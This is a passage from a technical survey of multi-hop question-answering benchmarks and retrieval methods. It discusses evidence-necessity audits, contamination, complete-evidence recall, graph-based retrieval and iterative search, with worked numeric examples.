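The first condition requires the model to fail the opening question when it has no text. In the second, $q_2^{\text{masked}}$ is the follow-up question without the bridge ("Who succeeded ___?"), and $C$ contains the correct paragraph and nine distractors. If the model still finds Pohamba, the pair doesn't require both facts. In practice, the researchers used cut-offs for word overlap instead of requiring an exact mismatch. Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the opening ones. Paid workers then turned the surviving pairs and longer chains into 24,814 natural questions with two to four hops.

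The distractors also had to look like evidence. Trivedi and colleagues removed the bridge from the query when searching for them, and took them only from paragraphs that could serve as gold passages for other questions. A model that never saw the question could pick out the gold paragraphs with 66.4 F1 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but it scored zero with the new distractors.

The researchers compared MuSiQue with two older datasets by testing models that could not reason properly because part of the input was missing. All scores are F1 for the answer:

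| What the model or person sees | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Only the paragraphs, without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The question, but never all the facts together (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Everything (people) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model could get half the available points without seeing the question. MuSiQue is much better, in large part because of its filters. The one-paragraph model scored 59.2 on a version made without them. A second edition pairs every question with an unanswerable counterpart whose paragraphs lack one of the needed answers. When a model had to judge both questions in a pair correctly to score, the one-paragraph score fell to 2.3.

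However, the filters could only remove questions that the models of 2021 could answer. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored over 26% F1 on MuSiQue without seeing any paragraphs. The question-only model of 2021 had scored 4.6%. Newer models have learned more of the answers, so designers have to repeat necessity checks on each new model.

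### Measuring necessity by deletion

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran such a check on current models. A model first answers each question with all the text. The researchers then remove one needed piece of evidence, ask again, put it back and remove the next. The *behavioral necessity rate* (BNR) is the average share of these deletions that make the model fail, counting only questions that it first answered correctly:

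$$\text{BNR}=\frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i\in I^+}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h\in H_i}(1-D_{ih})$$

Here $I^+$ is the set of questions answered correctly with the full text, and $H_i$ is the set of pieces of evidence needed for question $i$. $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers question $i$ correctly without piece $h$, and 0 if it doesn't. The formula averages within each question first, so that long chains don't count more than short ones.

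Suppose a test has 100 two-fact questions and a model answers 80 correctly. Deleting each fact in turn for those 80 questions gives 160 more runs. If the model still answers correctly in 96 of them, the other 64 deletions caused a failure, and the BNR is 64/160, or 40%.

That 40% can overstate the share of questions that need both facts. The 64 failures could come from 32 questions that need both and 48 that need neither, or from 64 questions that each need just one, in which case no question requires composition. Designers of two-fact tests should therefore also report how many questions fail under *both* deletions. If the BNR is $b$, the share of questions that need both facts lies between $2b-1$ (or zero, if this is negative) and $b$.

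A model might also fail after a deletion simply because the text has changed. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they removed a similar amount of unrelated text. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of four other sets. The last two sets in the table are adversarial versions of MuSiQue and HotpotQA, to which other researchers had added misleading chains of facts. The figures are averages over the three models, in percent:

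| Question set | BNR | Correct with all text | Correct with unrelated text removed | Correct with one needed piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

A model that ignores the first fact and reads the answer straight from the second would still have a BNR of 50% on two-fact questions, because deleting the second fact would make it fail. On MuSiQue's mixture of two-, three- and four-hop questions, the same behaviour would give about 41%. The models scored well below both figures on the first three sets, so they must often have answered correctly even after the passage stating the answer was deleted.

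That is probably due to memory, other text that contains the answer, and lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. One-passage shortcuts can't explain it. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Tao and colleagues deleted only the supporting sentences, so the rest of the paragraph might have helped. A closed-book run on the same questions would show how many the models answered from memory.

### Invented names and competing chains

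Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions in three steps. They replaced the people and things in each question and its evidence with invented ones, to keep the model from answering from memory. They split some facts into two statements that the model has to join. Finally, they added *competing chains*, which are complete paths through the text that lead to a wrong answer.

In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum. In the competing chain, Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A model asked where the son's manuscript is can't just look for a manuscript in a museum, because there are two. An ordinary distractor might mention West Museum without linking it to any manuscript, and a model could rule out that museum without knowing who wrote which manuscript.

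The Voss question could use the same technique. A designer might add "Lena Voss has kept geese in Harl since 2021" and "Harl has banned geese since 2034." A model that looks for any ban with a date would find two, and only the fact about Mira shows which one applies to her. Adding "Tarn has taxed beehives since 2027" would test the second step, because a tax doesn't make beekeeping illegal.

A model can still guess when a fact is missing, but more competing chains make a correct guess less likely. Suppose a model always fails without the second fact, but picks a chain at random without the first. With one competing chain, it would guess right half the time, so its BNR would be 75%. With four, its BNR would be 90%.

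On the rebuilt questions, BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered 68.5–83.5% of them correctly with the full text, so the questions had become harder but were still answerable. About two thirds of the models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain.

An experiment on 73 of the questions shows what each change contributed. Accuracy and BNR are in percent:

| Version | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, current models |
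|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten facts | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with competing chains | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Names and rewriting account for about half of the rise in BNR, and competing chains account for the other half. The chains sharply lowered the scores of older models such as GPT-4o, which fell from 71.2% on the original questions to 16.4%. Current models did much better.

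Two human reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. The other two questions had an ambiguous pronoun in the evidence. In the control deletions, removing unrelated text made the models lose 7–10% of their correct answers on the rebuilt questions, compared with 2–3% on the originals. Some of the 94.4% is therefore ordinary instability, but far too little to explain the increase.

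The method also worked on other material. On 81 questions from FRAMES, which is based on Wikipedia articles, it raised BNR from 7–8% to 89–90%. Tao and colleagues also wrote 216 new questions with long texts, for which BNR was 96.5–98.1%. On these, the average scores of 16 models ranged from 26.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6% for Claude Opus 5, so the best model can still largely solve a test that requires the evidence.

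### What a low BNR means

A model with a low BNR often did not need the deleted evidence to answer, but it may still be able to combine facts. The three models in the audit had a BNR of 27.4% on the original MuSiQue questions, yet they answered most of the rebuilt ones, where the evidence was nearly always necessary. They could therefore combine facts, even though the original questions seldom required it.

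BNR can be low even when a model does combine the two facts. If two passages state that Tarn banned beekeeping in 2031, a model can lose either one and still combine the other with the fact about Voss. A fair test therefore has to delete every copy of the fact. When the corpus is external, the designer also has to delete the copies from the corpus itself and rerun the search, in case the retriever finds another route to the answer.

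High BNR values also need caution. Tao and colleagues point out that BNR measures whether the model still gives the answer after text is deleted, not what happens inside the model. A model might be able to answer without the deleted text but decline to do so when evidence is missing, and the deletion would still count as a failure.

### Contamination, and why new documents are not enough

Contamination means that a test's questions, answers or underlying facts were in a model's training data. FRAMES seems to be an extreme case, because the three models answered about 98% of the original 81 questions correctly and rarely needed the evidence.

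Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, illustrate the problem with questions about films and sport from March 2024. They put the questions to Qwen models without giving them any text. Qwen2-72B, whose training data ended in June 2023, correctly answered 24.4% of the film questions and 16.2% of the sport questions. Qwen3-32B, whose data ran to mid-2024, correctly answered 43.9% and 32.7%, although it is less than half the size. On sports facts that change quickly, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 27.4%.

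Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain this, because the newer model's rating on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, was only 6.7% higher. That comparison is weak because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between them means little. The 84-point difference implies that the newer model would win about 62% of head-to-head comparisons, a substantial improvement. The quickly changing facts are better evidence, because a model can hardly work out a recent result by reasoning.

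HybridRAG-Bench generates new questions from scientific preprints published after the models' training data ended. A language model extracts facts from the papers and links them into a network. The software picks a path through the network, and a language model writes a question about the path's end point without naming the steps in between. The published version has 2,869 questions on AI, governance and bioinformatics, and about a third of them are multi-hop.

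On the regular multi-hop questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave these results, in percent:

| Condition | AI | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text, direct answer | 16.4 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| No text, with written-out reasoning | 25.9 | 24.8 | 18.1 |
| With retrieved passages | 41.8 | 35.2 | 34.7 |

Retrieval clearly helps, but the model still answered up to a quarter of the questions correctly with no text. Its training data ended in October 2023. New papers repeat many old facts, and a model trained on earlier work in the field can guess others, so a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the model needs the paper to answer. Designers who use recent documents should still run the closed-book check and remove the questions that models answer correctly.

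Lin and colleagues also had three people review 100 questions per field, and report that every multi-hop question in the sample needed several steps. This is encouraging, but HotpotQA also relied on human judgement, and a deletion test would be stronger evidence.

### Do invented names make the task artificial?

Invented facts are better than recent ones at keeping a model from answering from memory, but tests that use them may not reflect real use, where people ask about real things and models answer partly from background knowledge. Gu and colleagues add that when a model fails such a test, it is unclear whether the reasoning was too hard or the model lacked the knowledge it normally relies on.

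They address this by building two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Each invented name has the same type as the name it replaces, and related names change consistently, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The difference in score between the two versions, which they call the *knowledge advantage gap*, measures how much familiar names help. Retrieval reduced this gap, but models still did better with real names even when they could look up the facts.

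This supports part of the objection, because a test with invented names will underestimate how well a model handles famous topics. But many practical uses involve private documents, such as a company's files, about people and projects that never appeared in training data. Those names may be as unfamiliar to a model as Mira Voss, so a test full of celebrities would overestimate how well it handles such documents.

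Invented names also seem to reduce accuracy only slightly on short chains. In the 73-question experiment by Tao and colleagues, renaming and rewriting lowered the accuracy of current models by only 1.9 percentage points, while BNR rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. Detkov and colleagues found a much larger drop with invented names, but on chains of six facts. Invented names are therefore worth using in a two-fact test, ideally alongside a real-name version to measure the difference.

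In a corpus test, invented names can also make the search for the first fact too easy, because BM25 gives rare words more weight. Giving several people in the corpus the name Mira or Voss makes that search more realistic.

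## Why a single search often misses the second fact

A question that needs both facts is useful in a corpus test only if a system has some way to find them. Single-step retrieval searches once, using the question as the query, and gives the model the top *k* passages. On the Voss question, it finds one fact easily and almost certainly misses the other.

In the earlier example of 10,000 equally long passages, suppose that "local" occurs in 200 passages and "rule" in 100, which makes them worth 3.9 and 4.6 points. Five of the passages then get these BM25 scores:

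| Passage | Words shared with the question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Voss has kept bees in Tarn since 2020. | Mira, Voss, has, since | 19.5 |
| The local rule on parking has changed. | local, rule, has | 9.2 |
| Harl has kept its rule against ball games since 2024. | rule, has, since | 6.5 |
| Tarn has banned beekeeping since 2031. | has, since | 1.9 |
| The number 4 bus has run hourly since 2019. | has, since | 1.9 |

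With *k* set to 5, the model would get the passage about Voss and four passages about other rules. More than 1,500 passages score at least as high as the one about the ban, so *k* would have to be larger than that to be sure of including it.

Embeddings can't solve this either, because the retriever still scores each passage separately. Suppose we changed the first passage so that Mira Voss has kept geese in Harl since 2021. The Tarn ban would no longer matter, but its score would stay the same, because the question and the text of the ban are unchanged. So the score can't reflect that Voss keeps bees in Tarn, which is what makes the ban relevant. An encoder could learn to match questions about broken rules with passages about bans, but that would raise the score of every ban in the corpus.

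Kumar's HotpotQA measurements fit this account because the answer paragraph was harder to find than the other gold paragraph on bridge questions, but not on comparison questions. Each bridge question has eight distractors, so an AUC of 0.796 for the answer paragraph means that about 1.6 of them outscore it on average, compared with about 0.6 for the other gold paragraph (AUC 0.927). The gap was wider on 189 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that hide the second item, with AUCs of 0.708 and 0.979. Kumar also tried three embedding models on 200 HotpotQA questions, and all three ranked the paragraph without the answer higher, by similar amounts.

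### Complete-evidence recall

The usual way of reporting retrieval hides this problem. Let $G_i$ be the gold passages for question $i$ and $R_i$ the top *k* passages that the search returns. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{average recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{|G_i\cap R_i|}{|G_i|},\qquad \text{complete-evidence recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[G_i\subseteq R_i].$$

The second sum counts a question only if the search returned all its gold passages. A retriever that always found the passage about the person and never the one about the rule would have an average recall of 50% and a complete-evidence recall of zero. If every question has two gold passages and average recall is $r$, complete-evidence recall lies between $\max(0, 2r-1)$ and $r$.

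Real retrievers can come very close to the lower limit. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested ColBERTv2, a retriever that stores an embedding for each word or part of a word instead of one per passage. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, its top five passages had an average recall of 79.3% and a complete-evidence recall of 59.0%. Since each question has exactly two gold passages, ColBERTv2 must have found just one of them for 40.6% of the questions and neither for only 0.4%.

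Other measurements show similar gaps. Bacellar (2026), in *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, used a strong embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, to search for the evidence for 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, wrote 885 questions that each join two texts from French newspapers and parliamentary debates of 1887, and searched with Cohere embeddings.

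| Questions | Retriever | *k* | Average recall (%) | Complete-evidence recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ColBERTv2 | 5 | 79.3 | 59.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | ColBERTv2 | 5 | 68.2 | 37.1 |
| MuSiQue | ColBERTv2 | 5 | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| MuSiQue | NV-Embed-v2 | 5 | 69.8 | 37.6 |
| HistoriQA | Cohere embed-v4 | 10 | 54.6 | 37.5 |

In Bacellar's test, the search found at least one gold passage for 98.5% of the questions, but it found all of them for only 37.6%. On average, it found 69.8% of a question's gold passages. Some MuSiQue questions need three or four passages, which lowers the 37.6% figure, so a two-fact test should report two-hop questions separately.

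*Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026) examines which passage a search misses, using 5,288 HotpotQA questions whose answer occurs in only one of the two gold passages. NV-ColEmbed-v2, a retriever of the same kind as ColBERTv2, searched about 759,000 passages. Its top ten results included the passage without the answer for 91.1% of the questions, the passage with the answer for 61.9%, and both for 54.3%. The search therefore missed only the answer passage for 36.8% of the questions and only the other passage for 7.6%.

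### Reranking can make things worse

Many systems pass the retrieved passages to a *reranker*, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and gives the passage a new score. Rerankers usually measure relevance better than embeddings do, but most still process one passage at a time. If the input doesn't include the fact about Voss's bees, nothing in it indicates that the Tarn ban is more relevant than a passage containing the words "local rule".

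Bacellar reports that reranking sharply worsened search results for 66 MuSiQue questions. Before reranking, a search that combined embeddings with a graph of linked names put a particular gold passage in the top ten for 52 questions (78.8%). After reranking, that fell to 6 (9.1%), and the number of questions with every gold passage in the top ten fell from 38 to 1.

The sample is small, and Bacellar had selected the questions because the graph covered them well. The scoring also tracked the last gold passage in MuSiQue's list, but the list is shuffled, so that passage often wasn't the one with the answer. Embedding search alone had succeeded on 26 of the 66. The reranker did much worse than the search it was supposed to improve, so it may have some fault besides reading passages separately.

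Larger tests of reranking give mixed results. Pellet and colleagues found that it lowered complete-evidence recall from 15.5% to 12.5% in the top three and from 25.1% to 20.6% in the top five, but raised it from 37.5% to 56.0% in the top ten. The 56.0% is probably a misprint for 46.0%, which is the average of their results for the two groups of questions. Hoffer and colleagues saw improvements throughout. In their top five, reranking raised complete-evidence recall from 44.6% to 48.8% on HotpotQA and from 8.8% to 10.1% on MuSiQue. Because reranking can help or hurt, anyone who adds it should check complete-evidence recall at the *k* that the model will receive.

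Removing passages is riskier than reordering them. Kumar tested a filter that turned each question into a statement and kept only the passages that seemed to prove it. Given the five passages from an ordinary search, the filter let through only 35–46% of the gold paragraphs. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then scored lower on exactly correct answers than it did with all five passages, by 13.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, 6.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.2 on two-hop MuSiQue questions. When a reranker instead cut the five passages to two, the scores showed no statistically significant difference from those with all five.

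The filter fails because neither fact proves the answer alone. The Tarn ban, for example, proves that Tarn has banned beekeeping but not that anyone has broken a rule. When Kumar gave the same checking model both gold paragraphs at once and compared them with other pairs, its AUC rose from 0.664 to 0.881. Replacing the original question with the sub-question for a later step also helped the model identify the paragraph supporting that step, raising its AUC on MuSiQue from 0.546, barely better than chance, to 0.840.

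MuSiQue's creators wrote these sub-questions knowing the answers to the earlier steps. When another language model had to write them from the original question alone, AUC was 0.533, no better than before. When that model could also read the top search result, AUC rose to 0.637. As with the Voss question, it is hard to know what to ask next without reading the first fact.

### Are embeddings too small?

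A different explanation is that one point in space can't be close to every combination of passages. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind. Suppose a corpus has $n$ passages, and for every possible set of $k$ of them there is some query that ranks those $k$ first. Suppose too that the lowest score in the set always beats the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$, where scores run from −1 to 1. The number of dimensions $d$, which is the length of the list of numbers in each embedding, must then satisfy

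$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

The proof bounds the number of query points. Two different sets need query points at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around these points don't overlap. All these balls lie inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which can hold at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them.

Commonly used embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they easily meet this limit for two-fact questions. With a million passages, sets of two and $\gamma$ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions. Sets of 1,000 passages would need at least 3,296. The formula gives only a minimum, but *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) addresses how many dimensions are enough. It cites an older theorem that $2k+1$ dimensions, or five for pairs, are enough to separate every set of $k$ passages by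 some tiny margin. It also proves that the number needed for nearly the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size.

Real embedding models do far worse than this geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts about what people like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two texts mention it. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right texts into their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. Even when the search covered only the 46 texts that answer some question, no embedding model had both right texts in its top 20 for every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 texts and all the questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

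Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to how models embed the question. They kept the passage embeddings fixed and used the answer key to calculate the best possible query point for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these points retrieved at least 95% of the gold passages, whereas the points that actual encoders produced rarely retrieved more than 50%. Training helped little with new questions. On LIMIT, a trained encoder found every gold text for its training questions but only 6.8% for the other questions, although its training had included all the gold texts.

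Some query point therefore probably retrieves both the Voss passage and the ban. To choose it, an encoder would need the fact that Voss keeps bees in Tarn, which isn't in the question. LIMIT questions are easier in this respect, because each one names something that both of its gold texts mention. The LIMIT result is thus a reason to distrust embeddings when a question needs an unusual combination of passages, but it doesn't explain why a search misses the ban.

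### What can make one search enough

The simplest remedy is to retrieve more passages by increasing *k*. In tests by Hoffer and colleagues, BGE, a widely used embedding model, searched 759,000 passages. Its complete-evidence recall on HotpotQA was 54.8% with five passages, 63.5% with ten and 69.6% with twenty. On MuSiQue, it rose from 6.5% with five passages to only 15.7% with twenty. Retrieving more passages helps, but many questions still lack a fact they need, and the model has more irrelevant text to read.

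Naming both items in the question, as comparison questions do, also helps a single search find both facts. But naming Tarn and beekeeping in the Voss question would reveal the bridge.

The other remedies change how the search works, so that one passage can affect the score of another.

### Spreading relevance through a graph

*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes similarity search as taking a single step from the query. HippoRAG, which Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built, can take several steps because it links the corpus together in advance. A language model reads every passage and extracts short statements, such as (Tarn, has banned, beekeeping). The names and phrases become the nodes of a graph, and the statements become links between them. HippoRAG also links phrases with very similar embeddings, which might connect "bees" to "beekeeping".

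When a question arrives, a language model picks out the names in it, and HippoRAG matches each name to the closest node. For the Voss question, the only starting node is "Mira Voss". HippoRAG then spreads relevance from there with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method that Google developed to rank web pages. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) writes one step of the process as

$$\mathbf{v}^{(t+1)}=(1-d)\,\mathbf{e}+d\,\mathbf{v}^{(t)}\mathbf{T}.$$

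$\mathbf{v}^{(t)}$ lists the relevance of every node after $t$ steps, $\mathbf{e}$ puts all the relevance on the starting nodes, and $\mathbf{T}$ divides each node's relevance among its neighbours. The $d$ in this formula is a damping factor, not a number of dimensions. HippoRAG sets it to 0.5, so at each step half the relevance moves along the links and the other half returns to the starting nodes.

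Suppose the graph links Mira Voss to bees and to Tarn, Tarn to beekeeping and to a swimming pool, and bees to beekeeping. Suppose relevance moves both ways along links, and the relevance leaving each node is split equally among its links. After one step, Mira Voss has 0.50 of the relevance, and bees and Tarn have 0.25 each. At the second step, beekeeping receives 0.10 because relevance reaches it from both bees and Tarn, while the swimming pool receives only 0.04. The values settle at 0.57 for Mira Voss, 0.17 for Tarn, 0.16 for bees, 0.07 for beekeeping and 0.03 for the swimming pool.

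HippoRAG scores a passage by adding up the relevance of the nodes that occur in it, counting repeated mentions. The passage about Voss scores 0.90, the ban 0.24 and a passage about Tarn's swimming pool 0.20. The parking rule and the bus timetable score zero if they share no links with these nodes. The ban now comes second, although the question contains neither "Tarn" nor "beekeeping". But it ranks above the swimming pool only because of the link between "bees" and "beekeeping". Without that link the two passages would tie, and in a large town the ban would be one of hundreds of such passages.

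On 1,000 questions per dataset, HippoRAG changed complete-evidence recall in the top five as follows:

| Dataset | ColBERTv2 (%) | HippoRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.1 | 75.7 |
| MuSiQue | 16.1 | 22.4 |
| HotpotQA | 59.0 | 57.9 |

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute part of the large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA to the dataset's focus on named people and things, which suits a graph of names. Spreading relevance through the graph is also important on this dataset, where average recall fell from 89.1% to 61.4% when they ranked passages only by the nodes that matched the question. Most of HippoRAG's errors came from extracting names and statements, and relevance can't spread through a fact that the language model fails to extract. The three corpora had only about 6,000 to 12,000 passages each, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not tested the method on much larger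 ones.

### Searching with the model's own attention

INTRA, the system that Hoffer and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has no separate embedding retriever. It uses a model with two parts, an encoder that turns text into lists of numbers and a decoder that writes the answer. While writing, the decoder uses a mechanism called attention to work out which parts of the encoded text matter most. INTRA uses the same mechanism to search the corpus:

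1. The encoder processes every passage in advance.
2. BM25 finds ten passages for the question.
3. The decoder reads the question with those ten passages, and its attention produces a set of queries.
4. INTRA scores every passage in the corpus against these queries and keeps the best ones.

The model itself stays fixed during retrieval training, which adjusts only about 164,000 numbers that shape the queries. In the pool of 759,000 passages, INTRA had the highest complete-evidence recall in the top five on all three multi-hop datasets:

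| Dataset | Best other retriever (%) | INTRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.8 | 70.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.4 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue | 10.1 | 16.9 |

INTRA also beat the other retrievers on these datasets when Hoffer and colleagues expanded the corpus to all of Wikipedia, about 21 million passages. It was trained on other questions from the same datasets, so its lead might be smaller on a new kind of question.

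INTRA is especially good at finding the passage that ordinary search misses. On the 5,288 HotpotQA questions, its top ten results included the other passage but not the answer passage 19.9% of the time, compared with 36.8% for NV-ColEmbed-v2. But INTRA missed both passages more often, 6.2% of the time compared with 1.3%.

This preference for answer passages may work well on HotpotQA. Removing the answer passage from the decoder's context made the correct answer about 400 times less likely on average (a geometric mean), but removing the other gold passage made it only about 1.2 times less likely. So the decoder could often answer without one of the two facts, which fits the earlier audits of HotpotQA. The Voss question can't be answered without both passages, so a retriever has to return them both.

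INTRA isn't quite a single search either, because the model reads ten BM25 passages before it decides what else to look for. When Hoffer and colleagues removed those passages, complete-evidence recall on HotpotQA fell from 70.1% to 40.7%, below what BGE achieves with one ordinary search. Most of INTRA's advantage comes from reading those passages first.

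## Searching twice: procedure, gains and errors

Like INTRA, two-step retrieval reads some passages before searching for the rest, but it works with any language model and any retriever:

1. Search with the question as given.
2. Read the passages that come back.
3. Extract the bridge.
4. Write a new query that names the bridge.
5. Search again.
6. Answer from the passages found in both searches.

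On the Voss question, the first search returns "Mira Voss has kept bees in Tarn since 2020." The model extracts beekeeping in Tarn, adds the question's mention of a rule, and searches for "Tarn beekeeping rule". Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 passages mention Tarn and five contain the word "beekeeping". BM25 then gives these scores:

| Passage | Words shared with the second query | Score |
|---|---|---|
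| Tarn has banned beekeeping since 2031. | Tarn, beekeeping | 12.8 |
| Harl has no rule on beekeeping. | beekeeping, rule | 12.1 |
| Mira Voss has kept bees in Tarn since 2020. | Tarn | 5.3 |
| The local rule on parking has changed. | rule | 4.6 |

The ban tied with about 1,500 other passages in the first search but ranks first in the second. The wording of the query still matters. If the model had copied "bees" from the first passage instead of writing "beekeeping", the ban would have scored 5.3, the same as an announcement about Tarn's swimming pool.

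The procedure can stall at step 4. The passage about Voss doesn't mention a rule, so the model has to draw on background knowledge that towns sometimes regulate beekeeping. The phrase "local rule" in the question is a clue. If a user instead asks whether Voss can go on selling honey next year, a model that doesn't make the connection to local rules has no reason to search again. Even with the clue, the model might answer 2020, the only year it has found so far, or search for "Mira Voss rule" and get the same passage back. If other passages mention that Voss also keeps a caravan and a large dog, the model may have to check the rules on bees, caravans and dogs.

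### The chance of finding both facts

The chance that a two-step system finds both facts follows the chain rule of probability:

$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{first})\times P(\text{second}\mid\text{first}).$$

Suppose the first search finds its fact for 85% of questions, and the second search finds the other fact for 70% of those. The system then has both facts for about 60% of questions (0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595). It loses 15% of all questions at the first search and another 25.5% at the second.

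The same rule describes a single search. In the HotpotQA test by Hoffer and colleagues, a search that found the passage without the answer also found the passage with it about 60% of the time. For questions like the one about Voss, that share would be far lower. If a single search finds the first fact 85% of the time, and also returns the second in only 20% of those cases, it finds both for 17% of questions. The second search has to beat that 20%, which is easy when the question doesn't name the second item and hard when it does.

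Testers should measure the second factor only on questions where the first search succeeded. If they supply the correct first passage for every question, the result includes questions where the real system's first search would have failed, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, extend the rule to longer chains. If every search succeeds with the same probability $r$, given that the earlier ones succeeded, a chain of $k$ searches succeeds with probability $r^k$. They present this as a simplification, and measured results fall faster than the formula predicts.

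### Early forms of the second query

*Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a retriever that searches twice using embeddings, without writing a query in words. An encoder embeds the question for the first search, then embeds the question together with a retrieved passage for the second. The system scores a pair of passages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, by $P(p_1\mid q)\,P(p_2\mid q,p_1)$, where $q$ is the question. It follows up several candidates for the first passage, so the search can still succeed if the top result is wrong.

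On HotpotQA, the best pair contained both gold passages for 65.9% of questions, while a single search limited to two passages found both for 25.2%. With 20 passages, the figures were 80.2% and 52.1%. The model had to be trained on the passages in order, with the answer passage second, and a version trained without that order scored only 17.6% with two passages. The method therefore needs many training questions with labelled passages. It is also hard to diagnose, because nobody can read the second query to see why a search failed.

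Self-Ask (Press et al., 2022) replaced the trained encoder with prompting. The model writes a follow-up question, a search engine supplies the answer, and the model continues with that answer in its context. Because the second query is ordinary text, it can name the bridge entity and draw on any information the model already has.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind MuSiQue, presents IRCoT, which uses the model's chain of thought as the source of queries. One example question is "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The first search finds a page about this roller coaster that doesn't include where it was made. The model writes a sentence naming the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and that sentence becomes the next query. The loop ends when the model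 states an answer or after eight steps. A separate call then answers the question from the collected paragraphs.

They compared IRCoT with a single search on 500 questions from each dataset. Both systems used BM25, the same GPT-3 model and at most 15 paragraphs. IRCoT improved both the share of gold paragraphs found and the F1 score of the answers:

| Dataset | Gain in gold paragraphs found (points) | Gain in answer F1 (points) |
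|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 7.1 |

On a fourth dataset, called IIRC, IRCoT raised recall of the gold paragraphs by 21.2 points, but the answers didn't improve. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 already knew many of the facts, since it did about as well with no retrieval.

### What newer systems change

Self-Ask and IRCoT rely on instructions and examples in the prompt. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, both from 2025, instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises searching. PRISMA, built by Liu and colleagues, divides the work among a planner that writes sub-questions, a solver that answers them, and an inspector that checks the evidence and can order another search. For each training input, a role produces several outputs, and training makes those with above-average rewards more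 likely. The planner and the solver have separate rewards, because a single reward for the final answer wouldn't show which one made a mistake.

BridgeRAG (Bacellar, April 2026) needs no training and changes how the system ranks the second set of passages. It treats the top result of the first search as the bridge passage. A language model reads this passage and writes three new queries, and the system also searches for two names taken from it. The model then scores up to 20 candidates against the question and the bridge passage together. On the Voss question, it would use the fact about her bees when scoring the passage on the Tarn ban, which an ordinary reranker can't do.

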